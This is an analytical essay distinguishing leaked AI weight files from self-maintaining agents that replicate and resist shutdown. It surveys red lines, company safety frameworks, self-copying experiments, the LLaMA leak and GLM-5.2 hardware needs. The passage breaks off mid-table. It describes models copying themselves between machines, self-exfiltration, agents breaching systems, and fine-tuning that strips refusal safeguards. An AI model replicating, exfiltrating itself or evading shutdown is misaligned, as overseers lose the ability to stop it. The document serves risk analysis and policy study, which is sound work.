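# Leaked AI weights and self-maintaining AI agents: two meanings of "copies cannot be recalled"

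## Weights, running agents and what it means to recall a copy

Anyone who can read an AI model's files can copy them, and a program with access to the right files and machines could in principle copy itself. Researchers now commonly list self-copying among the dangers of losing control of AI, and among the proposed "red lines", meaning things that no AI system should ever do. They usually also warn that the copies could never be recalled.

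The claim that copies of an AI system "cannot be recalled" can mean two things. A file containing a trained model might leave its developer's hands, leading to copies on disks that nobody can find and erase. Or a running program might keep moving from computer to computer, replacing any copies that people shut down. People often use the same words for both, although a file and a running program persist for different reasons. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what an AI system consists of.

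### The parts of an AI system

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which are layers of simple computing units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. During training, a developer feeds the network examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer ends up with files containing the weights, which determine how the model responds to a given input. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

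Weights are numbers that do nothing by themselves. In *The Agent Escaped. Who Left the Door Open?* (Caimito Agile Life, 2026), software consultant Stephan Schwab explains that a separate program has to load them into memory, accept input, perform the computation and return the output. This process is called inference, and the program that does it is the inference code. Free inference programs such as llama.cpp and vLLM already exist for open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. A thief with the weights of a proprietary model would also need code that matches the model's design.

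Inference produces text or other data, and text alone changes nothing in the world. An agent needs a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Sources define these terms differently. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, a glossary from the AI model host Hugging Face, uses "harness" only for the loop that calls the model, handles its requests to use tools and determines when to stop. It uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions. Bengio and colleagues use "scaffolding" for both the tools and the connecting code. In the broad sense, the harness includes all of these parts, and an agent is a model running inside a harness and taking actions toward a goal.

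Schwab gives an example of how much depends on the harness. Somebody asks an office assistant built on a language model to summarise failed backup jobs, and gives it a tool for running commands on a diagnostics machine so that it can fetch the logs. That machine holds credentials for a second computer, which administrators use to reach the company's private systems, including a database server with no public address. The model proposes a command, the software executes it, and the assistant reaches a database that nobody meant it to see. Installed software, valid credentials and an open network path made every step possible. Schwab concludes that people should look for control in the system around the model. This is sound advice while people write and install that system, but it would help less against an agent that sets up its own harness on a server its former owners don't know about.

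A running agent also accumulates things that the weights do not contain, such as notes on its task, passwords, and perhaps the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI systems that could support themselves, an agent must, among other things, transfer these items to resume work on a new machine. Someone who copies only the weight file therefore gets the model but not any particular agent that ran on it.

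Running an agent also costs money, because large models run on specialised chips that need electricity and cooling. Dean Ball notes in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that most software costs almost nothing to run one more time, while every additional running copy of a frontier language model takes a meaningful amount of computation, and therefore money. Qu and colleagues divide an agent's running costs into inference, outside tools, rented servers and storage, transaction fees, and waste from failed attempts.

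Normally a company or a customer pays to run an agent. This sponsor can stop the agent by ending its process or revoking its credentials, and Qu and colleagues call termination in such cases "trivial". They are worried about an agent with no fixed sponsor. It would earn or otherwise acquire what it needs, work without continuing human participation, move or copy itself between providers, and change its methods when conditions change. Such an agent is self-maintaining, meaning that it obtains its own compute (the chips and related resources that AI runs on), replaces lost copies and adapts to attempts at removal.

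### A program on a disk and the same program running

The difference between a file and an activity is much older than AI and can be seen on any home computer. A web browser's program, for example, is stored on the disk as a file. When the user clicks the icon, the operating system reads the program's instructions from the disk into memory, sets aside working space and starts the processor on the first instruction. The result is a process. *The Abstraction*, a textbook chapter on operating systems (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2019), informally defines a process as a running program and describes the program on the disk as "a lifeless thing".

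If the user forces the browser to quit, the process ends and any half-written message is lost. The file has not changed, so another click starts the browser again. On Linux, the process can also outlast the file. If a user deletes the browser's file while the browser is open, the window usually stays open, because the system keeps the file's contents available until the process ends. Many processes can also run from one file at once.

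An operating system can also suspend a process, save its state and resume it later. Similarly, if somebody has kept a stopped agent's weights, harness, saved notes and keys, they may only need to restart it for it to continue where it left off.

Weights are to a running agent roughly what a browser's program file is to an open browser. The comparison is loose, partly because a browser takes so little computing power to run, and partly because an agent often spreads over several machines. Its harness may run on a small rented server that exchanges requests and replies with a model running in somebody else's data centre. Cutting off either the harness or the model's inference stops the agent, and neither has to be running near the disk that holds a leaked copy of the weights.

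### Permanence of information, activity and effects

"It cannot be recalled" may mean that nobody will ever manage to delete the weight file everywhere. One surviving copy on a disk is enough to make this true, even if nobody is running it. The phrase may also mean that nobody will ever manage to stop the activity everywhere, so that at every later date some agent is running somewhere despite efforts to remove it. This second claim is much harder to satisfy, because an agent needs working chips and electricity for every hour it runs, as well as a supplier who accepts its money or fails to notice it, whereas a stored drive can be left alone for years.

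Both senses appear in the work of Bengio and colleagues, in different chapters. Their discussion of open-weight models concerns the weights file. They write that weights, once released, "cannot be recalled", and that nobody can roll back all the existing copies. Hosting sites can take a model down, which puts off casual users, but anyone who saved a copy still has it. The developer can also publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

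Their chapter on loss of control concerns the activity of AI systems, in scenarios where they operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". They list continuing to operate despite attempts at shutdown among the capabilities such a scenario would require. The word "costly" covers cases in which people could stop the activity, but only through steps they would hate to take, such as switching off data centres that hospitals and banks rely on. A recall of that kind is technically possible but may never happen.

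An AI system's actions can also be irreversible. Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's network, publishes the patients' records and destroys the only backups. Neither stopping the agent nor deleting its weights would make the records private again. The agent could do all of this without copying itself, while running for a single afternoon on its developer's own machines.

### What recall would have to achieve

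The word "recall" comes from consumer products, as when a carmaker asks for its cars back, and European law also applies it to AI. *Article 3* of the Artificial Intelligence Act defines the recall of an AI system as any measure that aims to return the system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use after the provider has made it available to deployers (the organisations that use it). The Act uses "withdrawal" for measures that aim to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market.

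This definition suits a regulator dealing with a company and its customers, but it does not fit the warnings about copies well. A measure only has to aim at return or disablement, so a failed recall still counts as a recall. Nobody makes a stolen copy available to deployers in the ordinary way, and a self-maintaining agent may have no deployer at all. Return is a poor remedy for a file because someone who sends back a file usually still has it, unlike a driver who hands back a car. The definition also leaves out damage already done.

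In the warnings, recall must be defined more strictly, as an outcome in which a copy stops existing or running everywhere and does not come back. For weights, that means deleting every file that holds them, including backups and files on forgotten drives. For running agents, it means ending every process and preventing new ones from starting. The word is a stretch for a copy's effects, where the closest equivalent is repairing the damage, which is not always possible.

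Achieving one of these does not achieve the others. If investigators shut down every running instance of a leaked model, anyone with the files and suitable hardware can start it again. If they erase every file but miss one machine running the model, the weights are still in that machine's memory, and an agent with permission to write to a disk could save them again. Erasing the memory as well would end inference with that model, but it might not end the agent, because the agent's harness could send its requests to a different model. Ball in Hyperdimensional thinks that groups of agents could combine models from different developers, in which case there would be no single weight file to delete. The hospital may also restore its systems completely while the agent that attacked it keeps running elsewhere.

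Leaving effects aside, the location of the weights and the independence of the agent give four combinations:

| | No agent running unsponsored | An agent running unsponsored |
|---|---|---|
| Weights inside the developer's control | A chatbot that a company runs on its own servers | An agent on a rented server that pays a commercial service for inference out of its own earnings |
| Weights outside the developer's control | An open-weight model saved on a student's laptop | A leaked model running on machines that it rents with its own earnings |

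The left-hand column describes what is already common. Millions of people use hosted chatbots, and developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI have all published weights for anyone to download. The right-hand column describes what may happen in future. Qu and colleagues argue that the services agents would need to support themselves already exist, since some companies sell inference for cryptocurrency and some cloud providers let customers pay for servers with it. But they concede that evidence of agents supporting themselves over long periods in realistic conditions is limited.

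The top right cell covers agents that have no sponsor and possess no weights, but buy inference as ordinary customers do. The company that sells the inference can close an agent's account, which stops the agent unless it can open another one there or elsewhere. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 count as sponsored, and so belong in the top left cell, because OpenAI was still supplying their compute, even though no human had approved what they did. Ball points out that their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, where someone could have "pulled the plug".

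An agent without a sponsor is not necessarily hard to remove, either. Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence. An agent at the second level covers its own expenses but still depends on one host or account, so it can stop working if the host shuts down that instance, however much money it has. An agent at the third level can start replacements elsewhere, and one at the fourth can also change its tactics as platforms respond. Sponsorship also comes in degrees. A developer who shares a wallet with its agents can hinder them by withdrawing the funds, but can't do this to agents with their own wallets. The right-hand column therefore ranges from agents that one provider could quickly shut down to agents that might survive a concerted effort to remove them.

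### Why a point of no return depends on the difference

A point of no return is an event after which nobody can prevent or undo some bad outcome. The argument that weights that cannot be recalled create one must include a claim about what the particular model can do. Otherwise, every one of the many open-weight releases so far would have been a point of no return. A permanent file makes a dangerous capability permanently available, but somebody or something still has to run the model.

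If the argument relies on activity that nobody can stop, a leak is at most an early step. Defenders would still have time after the leak to find running copies and cut off their compute, and the outcome would depend on whether they could do so faster than the agents replaced their losses. A developer guards against a leak by securing its weights, but removing a self-maintaining agent takes the cooperation of the firms that sell servers, inference and payment services. The permanence of leaked files is not enough to show that nobody can stop the agents. That also requires evidence that agents can pay for themselves, replace lost copies and withstand removal.

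## What red lines and warnings say is irreversible

Since 2024, scientists, campaigners and AI companies have drawn up lists of things that AI systems should never do, or should never be able to do. Several include self-copying without permission, but the drafters rarely give the permanence of copies as their reason. Claims that nobody could delete a model or shut down an agent come mostly from other texts, which describe a danger without proposing a rule against it.

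### Red lines on self-copying

Later texts often cite a red line from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading AI scientists. In the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), participants at an IDAIS meeting in Beijing wrote that no AI system "should be able to copy or improve itself" unless humans explicitly approve and help. The red line covers both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability.

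The words "be able to" make this a limit on capability, so a model that could copy itself but never has would already be over the line. The AI safety organisation FAR.AI reads it this way in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, which describes the proposal as a ban on developing systems that can replicate autonomously. The signatories also want developers to use tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show in advance that their systems will not cross the line.

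The Beijing wording covers both files and running agents. If a model writes its own weights to a second server and nobody ever starts the second copy, the model has copied itself in the ordinary sense, although only one agent is running. The part about new systems is broader, because a model that trains a successor produces weights that did not exist before. IDAIS participants also ask for government registration of advanced models, partly to give governments ways to limit both the "distribution and operation" of dangerous ones. They therefore treat the spread of files and the running of models as two problems. They give no specific reason for restricting copying. The statement opens with a general warning about "catastrophic or even existential risks" from misuse and loss of control, and does not mention whether anyone could get the copies back.

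A World Economic Forum (2025) article on red lines for AI behaviour, published in March 2025, gives "engaging in unauthorized self-replication" as an example. This line forbids an act, while the Beijing line rules out an ability. The difference matters in cases like one that the news site Futurism reported in May 2026. Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, told several models to copy themselves between computers in a test network, and some succeeded. Because the researchers had asked for the copying, it did not break the World Economic Forum's rule, but it is evidence that the models have the kind of ability that the Beijing line rules out.

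In the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, signatories including Nobel laureates and former heads of state urge governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to act "before the window for meaningful intervention closes". The call does not mention copying, and governments could lose the chance to intervene without any model leaving its developer's computers, for example if companies came to depend on AI systems too heavily to switch them off.

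The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, which manage the campaign, give examples of possible red lines in the FAQ on its website, but note that the campaign does not focus on endorsing specific ones. One example would prohibit developing and deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisations credit this line to Chinese and American scientists, but it is looser than the Beijing statement, which requires human assistance as well as approval. If a company lets a model start extra copies of itself whenever customer demand rises, it has authorised the copying but may not be assisting with it. A strict reading of the Beijing statement would rule out such a system, while the campaign's version would allow it.

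A separate example, the "termination principle", would prohibit developing AI systems that "cannot be immediately terminated if meaningful human control over them is lost". This line is about running systems, and it is unclear how it applies to published weights, because the developer of an open-weight model can switch off its own servers but not other people's. Read strictly, the principle would forbid every open-weight release, including small models that hardly anyone considers dangerous. A looser reading would cover only systems that resist shutdown.

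CeSIA and The Future Society mention irreversibility as a reason for having red lines in general. They write that the main purpose of red lines is to prevent "the most severe and potentially irreversible harms". Such harms could include a pandemic or a nuclear war as well as a self-copying agent, so the phrase does not show whether the two organizations think copies are permanent.

### How company frameworks treat replication

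The campaigners also argue that AI companies' safety frameworks have begun to put red lines on AI behaviour into practice. They cite OpenAI's commitment to halt development of models with a critical level of skill at cyberattacks until it has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI makes no such commitment about replication.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides dangerous capabilities into Tracked Categories and Research Categories. A model that reaches a threshold in a Tracked Category needs certain safeguards before OpenAI deploys it or, at the highest level, develops it further. Research Categories are capabilities that OpenAI thinks could contribute to severe harm but that do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. They include "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation", defined as a model's ability to "survive, replicate, resist shutdown", obtain what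 it needs to keep running and grow, and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

This definition describes a running agent, close to what the previous section called a self-maintaining agent, so a stolen weight file would not meet it.

Replication had a higher status in the framework's first version, a beta from 2023, in which OpenAI tracked it as part of a category called Model Autonomy. The second version split this category into three. Self-improvement, an AI system's ability to speed up AI research, became a Tracked Category. Replication became a Research Category, as did "Long-range Autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

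One of Openai's five criteria for tracking a category is that the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or have no feasible way to remedy it. OpenAI describes the risk from self-improvement as "potentially irremediable". For replication and long-range autonomy, it says only that its threat models, or accounts of how the harm would come about, are not mature enough. An agent that nobody can shut down seems an obvious candidate for irremediable harm, but OpenAI does not say whether it agrees. For replication, the response it lists is to make it a Tracked Category, which would require thresholds and safeguards.

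The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to this reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He thinks it is a doomed strategy to defend only against dangers that one can describe in detail, "in particular autonomous replication". His objection is strongest if the harm is irremediable, because a company that waits for a detailed threat model may get it too late. OpenAI could reply that it can't write a useful test for a danger it can't yet describe. That is a reason to do the research quickly, but the danger is no smaller in the meantime.

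The definition is also limited to agents that cause severe harm "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". Cybersecurity is one of those categories, so an agent that spread by breaking into well-protected computers would probably fall under OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds. That leaves the replication category with agents that spread by other means, such as renting servers with stolen or fraudulently earned money. OpenAI may therefore have stronger rules against self-copying agents that can hack than the label "Research Category" suggests.

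This is the latest version that OpenAI is known to have applied, although a replacement may be close. In August 2026, Ana Maria Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, still used the framework to judge the model Astra and linked to the April 2025 announcement of the second version. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control partly as the inability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition also concerns a model's operation, and such a loss of control could happen on OpenAI's own servers without any copying.

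Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also moved away from replication as a threshold. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, treated early signs of autonomous self-replication as one trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a checkpoint for autonomous software work in general. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped self-replication entirely, according to the website Live in the Future, though this is a secondary account and deserves some caution.

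Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for models that could acquire resources and use them to run and sustain more copies of themselves on rented hardware. Like OpenAI's definition, it concerned agents that keep running. The company removed this threshold in February 2025, when it added thresholds for the kind of reasoning a model would need to undermine human control.

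A threshold marks the point at which a company should worry, but it doesn't explain how to shut down a model that has already spread. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap*, from the security news site SecureWorld, cites a report by Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that studies AI companies' safety practices. The report found that few of the top AI companies have published plans for shutting down a model that resists human control. The companies may have private plans, but outsiders can't judge from these documents how reversible the companies believe such an event would be.

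### Warnings about published weights

People who warn about weights are usually much more direct about permanence. Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that published weights "cannot be recalled". They are summarising evidence for governments and make no specific policy recommendations, so they state this as a fact without proposing a red line. The claim also applies to harmless models, since a weak translation model that thousands of people have downloaded is just as hard to delete everywhere as a dangerous one.

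Gipiškis and colleagues call this problem "non-decommissionability" in their 2024 catalogue of AI risks. A developer cannot permanently take an open-weight model out of service once other people have saved it. Each owner can easily turn off their own copy, but the developer has no control over what the owners do. The term is slightly misleading because it suggests a machine that nobody can turn off.

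OpenAI's framework deals with published weights more indirectly, listing their release among the changes that can make an earlier safety assessment out of date. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, its tests should include fine-tuning the model (training it further), because attackers could do the same. Such tests make sense if OpenAI expects that it won't be able to restrict the model after release, but the framework doesn't give this reason.

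### Warnings about agents that nobody can stop

Bengio and colleagues allow that people might regain control of AI systems, since they call this "extremely costly or impossible", but other warnings are worded less carefully.

In May 2026, Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, discussed his group's copying experiment in remarks to the Guardian, which Futurism quotes. He said that the world would soon reach a stage at which "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", because it could "self-exfiltrate its weights and copy itself to thousands of computers around the world". Self-exfiltration means that an AI sends its own weights out of the developer's control.

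In this sentence, Ladish moves from files to running agents. He starts with weights leaving a developer's computers and ends with an activity that nobody can stop. The phrase "copy itself" connects the two, but it is ambiguous. If it means that weight files end up on thousands of disks, the conclusion does not follow, because those computers might lack the chips to run the model. The conclusion is more plausible if the phrase means that a working agent starts up on each computer. Ladish may well have meant this, since the models in the experiment copied their harness along with their weights. Even so, he would need to add that defenders could not find and stop the copies faster than the agents made new ones, which nothing in the sentence supports.

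In the same article, Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity, mostly disputes a different step. He doubts that a model could copy itself so widely without anyone noticing, because the files are so large. If he is right, Ladish's scenario fails before anyone would need to shut the copies down. Even if future models are small enough to spread unnoticed, the existence of many copies would not by itself mean that nobody could stop them.

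In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Anthropic researchers William Zhou and Daniel Freeman look at small models and consider an agent that spreads across cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. They write that it would be "challenging to shut down" because it has "no centralized point to shut off". Both the claim and the reason for it concern running agents. The claim is also fairly modest, because an agent without an off switch may still be removable one device at a time, particularly if it spreads slowly, and Zhou and Freeman think such an agent might take days to double in number.

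Files matter in this scenario too, but as a means of keeping the agent running. Zhou and Freeman suggest that an agent could carry its weights from device to device, or download them again from a public website. The second method depends on somebody keeping the published weights online. The website could interrupt it by removing the file, but this would not affect an agent that carries its own weights.

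The headline of Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) strengthens the claim from "challenging" to "impossible", although the article itself quotes the original wording. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already warned in September that within a year AI might use "a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers) to take over "the entire internet". Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that the October research was interesting but had "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration".

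According to The Indian Express' *AI could 'self-replicate' and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* (2026), the researchers predicted "a future awash with agents", some outside human control, but distinguished this prediction from their experimental findings. A world that always contains some uncontrolled agents would resemble today's, which always contains some computer viruses. Whether it would be a catastrophe depends on what the agents can do.

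### The statements compared

The table sorts the statements by their subject, by what they would forbid and by the role that irreversibility plays in them.

| Source | Wording | Subject | What it would forbid | Irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | No AI "should be able to copy or improve itself" without approval and assistance | Files or agents | A capability | Not mentioned |
| World Economic Forum | "unauthorized self-replication" | Files or agents | An act | Not part of the line |
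| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | "before the window for meaningful intervention closes" | Neither | Leaves this to governments | Loss of the chance to act |
| CeSIA and The Future Society, on replication | "capable of replicating" without authorisation | Files or agents | A capability | A reason for red lines in general |
| CeSIA and The Future Society, on termination | "cannot be immediately terminated" | Running systems | Developing such systems | Implied by the line itself |
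| OpenAI, on replication | "survive, replicate, resist shutdown" | Running agents | Nothing yet | One possible ground for tracking, not applied to replication |
| Bengio and colleagues, on open weights | "cannot be recalled" | Files | Nothing | The central claim |
| Gipiškis and colleagues | "non-decommissionability" | Files | Nothing | The central claim |
| Bengio and colleagues, on loss of control | "extremely costly or impossible" | Running systems | Nothing | Part of the definition |
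| Ladish, in Futurism | "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI" | Moves from files to agents | Nothing | The central claim |
| Zhou and Freeman | "no centralized point to shut off" | Running agents | Nothing | Difficult, not impossible |

The texts in the table that would forbid self-copying barely mention irreversibility, and those that make irreversibility their central claim don't include a ban. This is partly because the texts have different purposes. A red line that many governments might sign has to be short, and Ladish was talking to a journalist. Still, anyone who defends a ban on self-copying because it is irreversible is adding an argument that the drafters mostly left out.

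The irreversibility argument is most needed for bans on capability, which are much stricter than bans on an act because they rule out systems that have never copied themselves. Such strictness is easier to justify if nobody could undo the first violation. A defender of the Beijing line would then have to say what the first unauthorised copy makes permanent. If it is the existence of the weight file, the same reasoning applies to companies that publish their weights on purpose, which the line on self-copying does not cover. If it is the activity of the agents, the defender needs evidence that people could not shut them down.

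## Why a leaked weight file is permanent, and what its permanence amounts to

Deleting every copy of a leaked model is practically impossible, for the same reasons as with a leaked film or a stolen customer database. A model differs in what people can do with the file and in how much hardware they need to do it.

### Why deletion fails

Suppose an employee of an AI company copies a model's weights onto a portable drive and gives the drive to a friend. The company still has its own files, so it may not notice the copying for some time. The friend's copy is as good as the original, because copying a digital file loses nothing. The friend can confirm this with a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the contents do.

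People who share models often publish the files' checksums. *GLM 5.2 DS4 GGUF*, the download page for a compressed version of a Chinese open-weight model, gives both a checksum and the exact size of the file, 262,147,193,504 bytes. Someone who gets the file from a stranger can use these to check that it is complete, even without access to the original source. On a home connection of 100 megabits per second, the transfer takes about six hours.

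The company then has to find out who has the file. If everyone downloads it from one website, the site's operator can delete it and may have a list of the downloaders' internet addresses. BitTorrent, a system for sharing files directly between users, has no such central point. It splits a file into pieces, and each user who downloads pieces also passes them on to others. If one user goes offline, the rest can keep sharing the file. Investigators can join and note the addresses of users who are active at the time, but they can't see who has since copied the file onto a drive and mailed it to a friend.

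Even if the company knows who has a copy, it may be unable to recover it. A court in California cannot order a search of a flat in another country, and the courts there might take months to act, or refuse. Some governments might want to keep the file.

Automatic searches don't help much either. A hosting site can block every file with a certain checksum, but changing a single character in a file changes its checksum. Files often change even when nobody is trying to hide them. A later version of *GLM 5.2 DS4 GGUF* stores the same weights in a new order, which changes the file but not the model. Other users have compressed that model in other ways. A complete recall would have to cover all these versions and any that people had trained further.

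Finally, nobody could confirm that a recall had succeeded. Finding no copies would prove very little, because a search over a network can't detect a copy on a disconnected drive. So even a company that had removed every copy would have to plan as if one were left.

Nobody can make a leaked model disappear, or prove that it has, but "permanent" is a slightly strong word. Drives fail, and people delete large files. A torrent stops working once its remaining users no longer have all the pieces between them. An obsolete model that nobody wants could therefore disappear through neglect. The warnings about leaked weights still hold, because neglect is unlikely to remove a model that was worth stealing.

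*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI models to illustrate the problem. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which runs on its own servers, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone.

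### The LLaMA leak of March 2023

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered researchers LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters. (Parameters are the numbers set during training, and nearly all of them are weights.) According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, researchers had to request access and accept a non-commercial licence. About a week later, a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent that let anyone download the models.

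VICE's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described the LLaMA leak as the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told VICE that some people had tried to get around the approval process, and defended sharing the model with researchers.

Other users soon put the files on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and on Hugging Face. Meta responded with takedown requests, describing one GitHub user's copy as an unauthorised distribution that infringed its copyright. That copy was offline by the time VICE reported on it. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, warned people against uploading the weights.

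These requests could work only where there was a company to receive them, and the torrent had no host. In June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and senior Republican of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They said that the full model had appeared on BitTorrent within days, and that models like LLaMA, once public, "will always be available to bad actors". They asked what Meta had done to track the model's spread and requested copies of its takedown notices.

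The senators were unimpressed by Meta's use of the word "leak". They thought Meta should have known LLaMA would spread widely with so few protections in place. Whether or not they were right, Meta had lost control of the weights, and its intentions didn't affect how hard it would be to get them back.

Their letter also mentions Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers built from LLaMA. The researchers took it down soon after its release, partly because it gave people false information. They could do this because they were running it themselves, unlike Meta with the leaked files.

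The LLaMA leak is good evidence that takedown requests don't contain a file once it is on a peer-to-peer network, but it is weaker evidence about what a determined government could do. There is no sign that police looked for copies, and Meta had less reason to pursue them once it began publishing the weights of later models, including Llama 4. If governments considered a model a weapon, they would search more seriously and hosting sites would cooperate more. Fewer people might end up with the file, but it would still be hard to prove that nobody had it.

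### What a holder can do with the file

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal to limit access to AI models according to their capabilities, lists what a developer can do with a model on its own servers: monitor its use, limit the number of requests, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off a customer or discontinue the model. The developer has none of these controls over a copy that someone else holds. The new holder can run the model, change it, put it in an agent and pass it on without the developer's help and probably without its knowledge.

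People who modify a model often remove its safeguards first. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Casper and colleagues point out that anyone with the weights can trivially disable these, since the model runs just as well without them. Developers also train the model itself to refuse certain requests. Removing that safeguard takes fine-tuning, for example on answers to questions the model would normally refuse. Thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned for this purpose already exist.

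Developers can make this kind of fine-tuning slower and more expensive, but Casper and colleagues think that enough of it can undo any model's safeguards. It also has to work only once because, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), whoever strips the safeguards from a model can share the result with people who lack the skill to do it themselves. LLaMA could be misused without this step. The senators reported that ChatGPT refused to write a message from a fake son asking for money to get out of trouble, while LLaMA wrote it.

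A more durable approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which filtering the data greatly reduced what models knew about topics relevant to biological weapons. In one case, filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training, but it also removed many harmless documents. However, one group found that a version of the method did not work on gpt-oss. It is also unclear whether filtering can remove knowledge of how to attack computers while keeping knowledge of how to defend them, because the two overlap so much.

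Filtering also has to happen before the leak. A company that never intends to publish its weights may prefer to rely on screening programs and closing the accounts of customers who misuse the model. If its weights leak, it loses both safeguards, and the model might be easier to misuse than one its developer had prepared for release.

The holder can also retrain the model for new purposes, teach it about recent events or combine it with other models. All of this takes work by a person, or by a program that is already running. A stored copy has the same knowledge ten years later as on the day of the leak. It lasts because people keep it. It doesn't earn money to pay for a server, and it can't move itself to another disk if the police come to seize it.

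The dangers of a leak are therefore mostly dangers of misuse. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks from open-weight models because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk compared with offering the same model as a hosted service. They would add it if such evidence appeared. Publishing weights puts far more copies beyond a developer's reach than a typical theft would, so their view is some evidence against treating a leak as a loss of control in itself. That evidence is limited, because there may not yet have been an open-weight model that could maintain itself.

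### Storing GLM-5.2 and running it

Developers of closed models seldom say how large their models are, so an open-weight model is a better example for working out what a holder needs. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, has 744 billion parameters according to the developer's page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*. (NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2* (2026) gives 753 billion, which hardly affects the results.)

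GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, its weight file takes up about 1.5 terabytes. Quantisation compresses a model by storing each parameter less precisely. At 4 bits per parameter, the file shrinks to 372 gigabytes. An ordinary two-terabyte drive can hold either version.

Running the model at normal speed takes much more expensive equipment, because the weights have to be in the fast memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do most AI computation. A common type of accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 4-bit version needs at least five of them. This leaves only 28 gigabytes for working memory, in which the model keeps track of the text it is processing, and long documents may need more.

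All of GLM-5.2's 744 billion parameters have to be available, even though it uses only about 40 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). It is a "mixture of experts", in which most of the parameters belong to groups called experts. It uses only a few experts at a time, but may use different ones for the next token. A user who surveyed the hardware requirements on the model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.2*, makes the same point and found that real files are larger than the simple arithmetic gives. The 4-bit versions take up about 446 to 465 gigabytes, which would require six 80-gigabyte accelerators. The setups in the survey use eight accelerators, each with more than 80 gigabytes of memory.

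People with less equipment can still run the model if they accept slower or worse answers. In *I tried to run GLM-5.2 on a 64GB Mac* (2026), software developer Andrea Borio describes running a version of about 262 gigabytes on a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory. His program kept the most frequently used experts in memory and read the others from the disk as needed. It produced about two tokens per second. Unsloth's *GLM-5.2-GGUF* reports about 21.6 tokens per second for a "1-bit" version on a desktop Mac with 256 gigabytes of memory. The label is misleading, since Codersera's *How to run GLM 5.2 locally* lists a 1-bit version at about 217 gigabytes, or more than two bits per parameter. Compression this heavy usually makes a model less accurate. Unsloth thinks the 1-bit version performs well, but bases this on one prompt, which is too little evidence to support the claim.

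At the low end, one program runs the model on a cheap computer by reading most of it from disk. Its developer, posting as vforno, presented it in *Getting GLM 5.2 running on my slow computer*. One commenter noted that the weakest machines ran at only 0.05 to 0.1 tokens per second and considered this too slow for most purposes.

The table shows how long each of these setups would take to produce a page of about 500 tokens, and a million tokens, which an agent might use in a long series of tasks. The times are the number of tokens divided by the generation speed, and they leave out the time the model needs to read its input.

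| Setup | Tokens per second | One page | A million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap computer, reading from disk | 0.1 | 83 minutes | 116 days |
| Laptop with 64 GB of memory | 2 | 4 minutes | 6 days |
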